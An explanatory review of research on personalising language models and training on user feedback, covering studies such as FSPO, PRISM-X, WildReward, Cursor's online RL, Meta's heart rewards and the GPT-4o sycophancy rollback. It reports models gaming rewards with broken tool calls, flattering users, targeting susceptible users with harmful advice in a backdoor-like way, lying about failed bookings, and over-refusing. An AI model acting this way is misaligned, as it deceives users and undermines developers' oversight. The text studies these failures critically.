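A language model can also adapt to a person without any change to its parameters if developers put that person's earlier choices in its prompt. The dialogue system that Blair and colleagues built works this way. Few-shot preference optimisation (*FSPO*; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to adapt better from such prompts. In each training step, the model reads several of one person's choices and then learns from another choice by the same person. Reading the examples replaces MAML's inner step.

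Collecting enough choices from real people would have been expensive, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million with AI models. Their largest set had 1,500 invented people. Many of the first descriptions of these people were too vague to determine a choice. If a description did not mention diet, for example, that person might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. They had a model add details to the descriptions until the choices became consistent.

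In simulation, FSPO's responses beat those of the original model 82.6% of the time. IPO, a relative of DPO that learned one set of preferences for everyone, reached 72.4%. When the FSPO model wrote a description of the user before answering, its win rate rose to 90.3%, almost as high as when the original model received the true description.

Success in simulation needs checking with people, because AI judges can overrate personalised responses. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that people considered personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although AI judges widely rated the personalised ones as better.

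Singh and colleagues ran a study in which 50 people first made some choices and then compared responses to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's responses to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of an ordinary supervised fine-tuned model 72% of the time. This is good evidence that training on invented people can help real people. But the study left out IPO, the strongest unpersonalised method in the simulation, so it cannot show how much of the preference was due to personalisation. The questions were also mostly about recommendations, because the researchers avoided personalising on values.

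### Why the gains are small

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison that the FSPO study lacked. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants came back and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a small Llama model. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, and the third also had a learned embedding for each participant. The fourth received information about the participant in its prompt.

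| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Also adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's choices produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that people want many of the same things from a model. They add that the shared model may already have adapted to individuals indirectly, since people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. The prompted model did poorly partly because its replies were shorter, and a stronger model might use the same information better.

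Eldagla and colleagues also found little benefit from personal adaptation. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Removing the personal part changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points. When they adapted the model to 60 new people using five comparisons each, it did about one point worse than the shared part alone, though this was within the margin of error.

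If people do want different things, the data may include too few judgements from each person to show it. This is plausible for PRISM, but the 200 people in the Community Alignment test had a median of 225 comparisons each, and adaptation did not help even those with more than 250. The method can also find large differences. Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups had opposite preferences, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person.

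People's inconsistency limits what more data could achieve. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. By the same reasoning as for InstructGPT's labellers, even a perfect model of each person would predict only about 68% to 80% of their choices. The sample is tiny and the task differed from PRISM's, but a score of 65% on PRISM may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

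The models could also be missing real differences. Eldagla and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, used the fixed internal representations of a reward model trained on general preferences. Such training does little to preserve distinctions that matter to only a few people. The altered PRISM data cannot rule this out, because the researchers inserted the differences directly into those representations.

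How well a shared model does probably depends on what people are comparing. If one response is accurate and the other is muddled, nearly everyone will choose the first, and a shared model will do well. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that ordinary samples from one model rarely included a reply expressing traditional values, so most comparisons may not involve the values people disagree about. When Blair and colleagues asked about respect, a network trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on personal preferences, attributes the success of models given no information about the user to a partial overlap between personal and general preferences. One such model with 7 billion parameters scored between 66% and 75% in three subject areas, and a related model with 20 billion did worse in all three.

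The small gains are good evidence that people agree about most of the comparisons in these datasets, but weak evidence that they share values. A more informative experiment would give the same people both ordinary comparisons and ones designed to divide them, with enough repeats to measure each person's consistency.

### Personal preferences and shared values

In meta-learning, outer training optimizes the shared starting point to be easy to adapt. That starting point is not necessarily the values people have in common, and it may describe nobody. If half of people put all their weight on warmth and the other half put all of it on directness, (0.5, 0.5) is a natural place to start, although no one holds those weights.

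The common part in Eldagla and colleagues' method has a better claim to represent shared preferences, since it predicts choices without any adaptation, even for people who were not in the training data. But it is only the best single summary of many choices, and it does not show that people would endorse those preferences as a standard for everyone or accept the procedure that produced them.

Adapting to a person can conflict with values that most people share. A reward model that accurately learns that a user likes being agreed with will train a more sycophantic policy. In *PRISM-X*, both fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the others and more likely to act like a friend, and people rated replies with these traits more highly.

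A personal reward also leaves out everyone except the user. This rarely matters for a question about grief, but it does matter when someone wants help writing a cruel message to a colleague, because the colleague has made no choices for the system to learn from.

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) lists benefits of adapting to individuals, including more control for users and better service for people whose dialects or disabilities current models handle badly. It also warns that adaptation could reinforce people's biases and divide them into groups that hear only their own views. Its concern about profiling people without their consent applies especially to learning from few judgements, because the less a person has told the system, the more it must infer from people who seem similar.

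### Limits on adaptation

*Personalisation within bounds* proposes limits in three tiers. National or international rules exclude some behaviour for everyone, organisations can add their own restrictions, and users adapt the model within those limits. For example, a user could have a rude assistant but not an extremist one.

Cai and colleagues suggest two ways to build such limits into a system, though their own system uses neither. Developers could add safety constraints during meta-training, or pair the personal reward with a shared safety model that blocks unacceptable responses. The second is probably more dependable if the first only adds a safety score to the personal reward, because a strong enough personal preference would outweigh that score. Cai and colleagues also warn that a reward learned from a few choices is easier to exploit, which is another reason for a check that does not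 depend on the user's data.

Users may also want limits on what a system learns from. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 on average. Methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 53.

Even a harmless preference can be inappropriate in some contexts. Someone who likes jokes in their chats may not want them in a letter to a court. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when to set a stored preference aside. Three people judged whether each preference should affect a particular response, and the benchmark kept only the cases on which all three agreed. It dropped cases such as unusual formatting in formal writing, which some annotators found easier to read and others thought inappropriate.

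## Learning from users after release

Users of a released model judge it constantly, usually without being asked. They press a thumbs-down button, correct a date, rephrase a question, or copy the answer and leave. Developers can train on these reactions, which cost far less than ratings from hired judges and come from people with a stake in the answer. But most users are trying to get something done, not label data, so developers have to work out what each reaction means.

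| Signal | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a heart | Whether the user liked the response | Few people press the buttons, and tone may matter more than accuracy |
| A correction | What was wrong | The user may be mistaken, or may want something only they want |
| A rephrased request | The response missed the point | The first request may have been unclear |
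| Accepting a suggestion | It was good enough to use | The user may delete it a minute later |
| Continued use | The model is worth coming back to | Habit also brings people back, and no single response explains it |

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested whether heart and thumbs reactions predict continued use of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. New users whose share of hearted responses on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. Hearts are therefore a reasonable predictor of who stays, but people also return to things that aren't good for them. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the chatbot that had left them less willing to apologise.

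### From a conversation to a training example

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers read 200 of the messages and found the sorting mostly accurate, but some of the complaints came from people whose requests ChatGPT had rightly refused.

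The count depends on what qualifies as feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified messages from the same collection and included as feedback any new attempt that refined or clarified the request. By that definition, about 36% of follow-ups contained feedback, twice the share that Peng and colleagues classified as negative.

Suppose the panicking speaker gets the blunt reply and writes back, "I have practised. I asked how to calm down." *WildReward* turns such an exchange into a training example as follows:

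1. Developers cut the log into records, each with the conversation so far, the latest request, the response and the user's next message.
2. An AI model sorts the next message into one of five levels: rejection, correction, unclear, engagement (such as a relevant follow-up question) or explicit satisfaction. When in doubt, it chooses "unclear". The speaker's message is a correction.
3. The developers look again at unclear messages. If the user gave positive feedback within two turns, on a closely related message, they count the unclear one as positive too.
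4. The AI model checks whether any rejection or correction is a complaint about a justified refusal, and if so the developers change the label.
5. They discard whatever is still unclear and number the four remaining levels from 1 to 4. The finished example contains the conversation, the request, the blunt reply and the number 2.

There is no second reply to compare, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not apply. Instead, the reward model estimates the probabilities that the user's satisfaction with a response is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its score is one plus their sum. If the estimates for the blunt reply are 80%, 30% and 5%, it scores 2.15. Because the true label is 2, training pushes the first probability up and the other two down. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score predicts the user's satisfaction on a scale that is the same for every prompt.

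The process produced 186,000 examples. The larger of the two *WildReward* models, with 8 billion parameters, had mixed but respectable results on standard tests against reward models trained on preference pairs. It scored 69.7% on a test of whether reward models are swayed by style and length, while the best of the others scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, it scored 86.0%, behind seven of the eight others. Peng and colleagues also used it to train a Llama model with DPO. Training on fresh responses raised the Llama model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, but training on responses collected beforehand barely changed it.

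The fourth step used an AI model's judgements about refusals to change only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, but this made the smaller reward model much more cautious. When the prompt was dangerous, the reward model preferred a refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrected labels and 28.5% without them. Peng and colleagues stress this improvement, but the correction also made the reward model worse on harmless prompts, where it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

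### Using what the complaint says

A label that marks a user as unhappy does not record why. Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), a method from Jin and colleagues, uses the user's complaint itself. A model rewrites the original reply to address the complaint, and the two replies form a preference pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). The model is also given a summary of what the user seems to like, drawn from their past conversations. For requests with no follow-up, a second version of RLHI generates 64 responses, and a reward model uses the summary to pick the best and worst.

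They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and had an AI judge compare its responses with ChatGPT's originals, taking the user's history into account. Training on the rewrites raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. But training on rewrites made without seeing the user's complaint reached 46.3%, so the complaints account for less than a third of the gain. The second version reached 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for the same training with a reward model that ignored the user's history. Ten people who compared responses preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

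RLHI's training data were fixed. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's responses in the logs with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so the users' complaints were originally about different text. No user reacted to the model that RLHI trained. Jin and colleagues expected major gains from a live loop, in which users would react to the model being trained, but had not built one.

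*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from users' follow-up messages without rewriting the model's responses. Developers run the same model on the conversation twice, once as it was and once with the user's follow-up added, and compare the probabilities it gives to each token of its original response. If the user asked for a more direct answer, adding that request makes the opening filler less probable and the answer itself more probable. Developers then train the model towards the probabilities it gave with the follow-up included.

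All these methods depend on users' complaints being worth acting on, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that they usually are. They had models revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without it.

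Yet AI judges often failed to notice when feedback had fixed a problem. In the real cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed it, a strong judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are uncertain, because people agreed only weakly with the automatic check used to decide whether a problem was fixed. On responses that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where that check was reliable, the judge did better but still chose the right revision only 54.6% of the time for the large model.

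RLHI discards any rewrite that its reward model scores below the original. Without its quality filters, RLHI achieved only about a tenth of its gain, but the filters may also discard the corrections that only a user could have supplied.

### Cursor's accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a live loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

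0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. As with Reflection's reward for declining to answer, the developers choose the threshold, and with it how often the model interrupts people.

The training method requires reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

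Cursor later used a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports the company's A/B test, which compared versions by giving them to different users. Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

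Composer also exploited two loopholes in its training. The developers had been discarding examples in which it called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by scoring broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. When monitoring showed the rate of edits falling, the developers changed the reward.

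Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. The argument is convincing for programming, where users can run the code, but much less so where they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Learning overnight from polite customers

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested what happens when such a loop runs for weeks with nobody checking it. A very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, shopped in a simulated online store for simulated customers. Each day it attempted 30 purchases, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its score for how well its purchases matched new requests started at about 13 out of 100.

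| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 | Score later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 64 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself, after hearing the customer | 15 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model reading the customer's reaction | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0–3 in three | – |
| The same, but ignoring reactions that gave no clear verdict | 53–60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9–22 and 0 after 60 days |

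The model that judged itself reached 52 in the first week, then declined. The customers in the last two rows reacted more realistically, and politeness ruined three of the runs in the third row. On the first night, the reader mistook messages such as "thank you so much for trying" for praise of a purchase that never happened. A new reader that first checked whether the customer had given a verdict avoided most such mistakes. Clear verdicts were rare, so the four surviving runs with the new reader learned from about two attempts a day, nearly all of them successful. They still declined after the second week, for reasons Kongsilp does not know.

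Across 97 two-week runs, those with more failed attempts among their lessons ended with much lower scores. This correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, because the runs all began at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven runs ended with a score of 3 or below.

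A second test used customer-service tasks in which customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely, and the system that read their reactions interpreted them correctly, but 80% of the accepted attempts were failures. After training on these reactions, a somewhat larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. Reading the reactions more accurately could not have prevented this, because the customers did not know whether the agent had succeeded. Training on true outcomes also lowered the score, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successes came from one kind of task.

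These models were tiny, and in the shop they learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. A larger model might judge itself better and be less affected by one bad lesson. But the point about customers who cannot see the outcome holds for models of any size, and it applies to much of the advice people ask for.

### Hearts and thumbs

Meta's experiment with hearts used approval directly as a reward. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version:

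| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful, and with the largest weight on the heart reward, it sometimes said goodbye in every message. People often give a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had received twice as many hearts as average, and the reward model learned to favor farewells. The model also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores because few people send a heart after a model refuses their request.

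OpenAI's failure with user feedback was far more public. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users can favour agreement as paid judges do. OpenAI does not report a version trained without the ratings, so the case can't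 show how much of the damage they caused.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the model in an A/B test and liked it. This was weak evidence because the test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

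The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to what hands-on testers notice. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

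### When only some users can be won over

GPT-4o became more flattering to so many people that the change was obvious within days. But a model could also learn to behave badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved of responses that would harm them. In conversations about personal problems, the models learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and give everyone else sensible advice, even when those users made up only 2% of the total.

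The model learned to look for such people without being instructed to, because using a detail in someone's background raises the reward if it predicts what they will approve of. The same process makes a model give beginners simpler explanations. Williams and colleagues point out that personalisation gone wrong can look just like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present.

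The users in the experiment were AI models, and in the main version their background descriptions made the susceptible ones easy to spot. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called them gullible. The study shows that the incentive exists and that ordinary training can lead a model to act on it, but not that any released model has done so.

Later work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with susceptible users making up half of the users in each. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as a life coach, but more when acting as a general assistant that gave advice or discussed politics. The researchers traced the reversal to details such as the model's assigned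 role and whether it had to infer who was susceptible. In the coaching setting, the larger models found safe ways to earn high approval, such as using a better tone.

The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several responses to the same prompt, so training could only reinforce what the model already tended to say. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful response could enter the training data if it scored well.

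### Safeguards

Developers can filter the feedback before they train on it. This can work well when they know what to look for, as with the 572 relabelled refusals. Meta tried to remove unsafe examples from its heart data but saw only marginal improvement, so it relied on the separate safety reward instead. Williams and colleagues had an AI judge remove conversations it considered harmful. This often reduced the harm, but in one setting it made the harm subtler. A booking assistant had learned to tell customers that a failed booking had gone through. With the filter, the assistant stopped lying and began talking customers out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the personal-advice setting, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

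Tests can catch what filters miss if they measure something other than the approval the model was trained on. Cursor runs its own programming tests on each new version of Composer before release. General safety tests are a poor substitute for knowing what might go wrong. The harmful models in Williams and colleagues' study often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would go on to exploit people, although a sycophancy test did in the general-advice setting.

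A better test for targeting would compare the model's responses to similar requests from different kinds of people, as Eshuijs and colleagues' main measure does, because an average over all users can hide harm to 2% of them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on decisions about policy, finance and health. It measured separately how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether those tactics changed what people believed and did.

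Developers could also delay an update until they know whether the customer returned the shoes, so that a polite thank-you matters less. Kongsilp suggests learning from such later events, and Cursor already checks whether edits stay in the code. None of these studies compares delayed with immediate updates, and waiting has drawbacks. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as continued use are much harder to predict from a single response. The model may also have changed by the time the outcome is known, and Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's behaviour makes over-optimisation more likely.

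OpenAI restored GPT-4o's old behaviour within days by rolling it back. Rollback depends on somebody noticing the problem, which is harder when a model misleads a few people who are pleased with the result than when it flatters everyone. It also doesn't help people who have already acted on the model's advice. A company that releases a version every five hours can return to many earlier versions, but it has little time for the kind of hands-on testing that the only warning about GPT-4o came from.

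### Consent and the people who stay silent

A user who presses a thumbs-up button is deliberately judging a response, even if they give no thought to training, whereas a user who rephrases a question is only trying to get an answer. Participants in *PRISM-X* made a similar distinction, rating learning from explicit judgements as much more acceptable than inferring preferences from chat history.

Researchers can ask users for consent first, but this changes who takes part. *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of people's choices in interactive stories, recruited unpaid volunteers through a programme for people who like to try unreleased Xbox features. Its researchers replaced user identities with codes and banned malicious use of the data. The volunteers knew they were taking part in an experiment, but they cannot be expected to represent the public.

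Feedback from ordinary use is selective too. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's responses received a heart, and they clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% of the reward model's training data so that it had enough positive examples. The trained model then gained the most hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users who got a simple answer, such as a train time, and left without reacting had almost no influence on the result.

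The choice of product and signal can even reverse what users seem to want. When Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations, 84.5% appeared to favour serious, formal responses and 4.9% casual, humorous ones. Training on heart reactions, by contrast, made Meta's model bubblier. The two groups were using different products for different purposes, so neither result can be assumed to hold for users in general.

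Frequent users also leave more messages than occasional ones, and people who quit because they dislike a model leave none. Spreading the data over more people helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from a similar amount of data from only ten, and Peng and colleagues found the same when they increased the number of users tenfold. But adding users from the same service still leaves out people who don't use it. *WildReward* covers only conversations in English and Chinese, so adding more of them would not show what speakers of other languages would complain about.

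Even a representative sample of user feedback would mix corrections that apply to everyone with personal preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it put 47.9% in that category. For example, a user might point out that a recipe leaves out the cooking time, which is a fault for every reader, and add that the dish should have been vegan, which is a personal preference. If a developer trains the shared model on both comments, it will give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

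## Whether trained behaviour holds in new situations

Suppose training has taught a model to be kind and honest with people who are panicking about presentations. Its developers want the same kindness and honesty in response to requests that no judge ever saw. They can't try every possible request, so they test the model in situations that differ from its training in particular ways. The tests below run roughly from easy to hard:

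| What is new | Example | What passing would show |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Someone panics about a job interview | The model learned more than how to answer its training prompts |
| The judges | People who supplied no training data assess the replies | Training captured preferences that other people share |
| The domain | A programmer asks whether some code is ready to release | The behaviour does not depend on the subject |
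| A long task with tools | The model edits the slides itself and reports what it changed | The behaviour extends from what the model writes to what it does |
| Deliberate pressure | The speaker orders the model to praise the slides, or someone retrains it to flatter | The behaviour survives attempts to remove it |

The order is only approximate. A model could handle programming questions well and still disappoint judges from another country.

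### New prompts and new judges

OpenAI's InstructGPT passed early versions of the first two tests. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to its training. They also hired a second group of labellers who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did.

In a similar test of the reward models, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained the models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on, so most of what they learned from some labellers also applied to others.

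However, both groups of labellers came from the same suppliers, although the second group had not taken the screening test. The result shows that contractors doing the same job share many preferences, but not that the public does. In the PRISM simulations, panels of white Americans tended to pick models that suited non-white participants less well.

Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when training InstructGPT, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. When InstructGPT had to rely only on information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

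### From one domain to another

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts using about 65,000 human comparisons, then tested them on news articles without further training. The largest model's summaries were only about half as long as those of a model trained on news summaries, but people rated them almost as highly. The reward model also transferred, matching people's choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which people agreed with one another.

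The standard was fairly low, because labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summaries that the news model had learned to imitate. The Reddit-trained model also beat one that had learned only by imitating Reddit summaries, but it had the comparisons as extra data. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of new human-written summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model did better because comparisons generalise better than examples or because it had more data.

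In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RLHF on the same move from Reddit to news, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. They also tested instruction-following models on requests from other datasets and on requests with several steps. RLHF did better than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, particularly as the inputs became less like the training data. Its advantage was less clear in how far each model's performance fell between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

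RLHF also made the models' responses less varied. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, meaning and logical consistency. Responses to the same prompt were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT, and responses to different prompts were too, on some measures. The two findings may be related, since a model that has learned one kind of good answer will tend to give it everywhere. That is welcome if the answer is honest, but less so if people want different answers, as when some grieving people want a religious reply and others a secular one.

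Later work on reasoning suggests that the training data may matter more than the method. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but RL had used eight attempts at each problem. SFT on as many attempts in total as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, generalised about as well.

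The larger datasets contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, which seem to have helped with unfamiliar tasks. An RL-trained model had written 90% of the examples in the most successful mixture, so RL still played a part. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) adds that SFT can appear to memorise because developers train on prompts with fixed wording. With more varied prompts, SFT matched or exceeded RL on several decision-making tests.

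These studies used tasks with checkable answers, so their results may not apply to values. But they suggest that RLHF may have generalised better in Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues' study because it exposed the model to more responses, rather than because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

RLHF can improve a skill that the human feedback barely covers. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models that could already program, using feedback that contained very little code. The largest model became somewhat better at programming, but the smaller ones became worse. However, a better prompt improved the original large model slightly more than RLHF did, and RLHF did not help when the prompt contained buggy code.

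### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports a much broader test of whether good behaviour transfers. It covers 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about serious risks and applying the same standards to everyone. A language model wrote conversations to test these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering.

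In one conversation, a manager wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The change requires a firmware update, and most of the robots are busy. The criteria for a good response include looking for a safer alternative, limiting any update to a few charging robots, planning how to reverse it and stating the remaining risk.

Jagadeesh and colleagues do not say who or what scored the responses during training. It was probably an AI model applying the criteria, since people could hardly have scored so many responses. If so, people mainly chose and described the traits. The study can therefore show whether trained behaviour generalises, but not whether continuing human judgement helps it generalise.

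The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One learned only from OpenAI's standard RL data, and for the other they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the second model scored 0.61 out of 1 and the first scored 0.41.

The more important tests were 53 benchmarks that the researchers had not built from the trait conversations. These covered deception, cheating, safety, health advice and related behaviour. The trait-trained model did better on 44 and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

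The researchers then varied what the 5% contained and what it rewarded:

| Conversations in the 5% | Behaviour rewarded | Tests | Result against the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | Beneficial traits | 53 benchmarks | Better on 44 |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | 19 benchmarks outside health | Better on 17 |
| No health or science | Beneficial traits | 10 health and mental-health benchmarks | Improvements across the set |
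| All 12 domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | 10 representative benchmarks | No significant improvement |

The health-only result is the best evidence of transfer between domains. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although the added conversations were all about health. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that such transfer initially surprised them. The reward seems to have been responsible, because the same conversations had no significant effect when the reward was for general helpfulness (last row).

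One possible explanation is that the model learned a general lesson, such as not claiming more than it can support, which applies to a medical study as well as to a computer program. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests to see whether models that behave well in one way also behave well in others. The scores were correlated more than chance would predict, but the average correlation was only 0.11. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about another, so developers need to run many kinds of test.

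### How much of the improvement is real

A model can do well on some of these benchmarks by refusing to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked at cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11.

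But seven of those 20 tests measured traits the model had trained on. On the other 13, the average improvement was about 0.06, with almost none on the test for scheming or the test for deception in the model's written reasoning. Refusing may be the right response to some of these test questions, but learning when to refuse is narrower than learning to be honest.

The model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. This is less likely on the 16 of the 53 benchmarks that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of those 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points. The average across all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The two sets of benchmarks also measure different things, which may explain part of the gap, but users would probably notice less improvement than the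 9.1-point average suggests.

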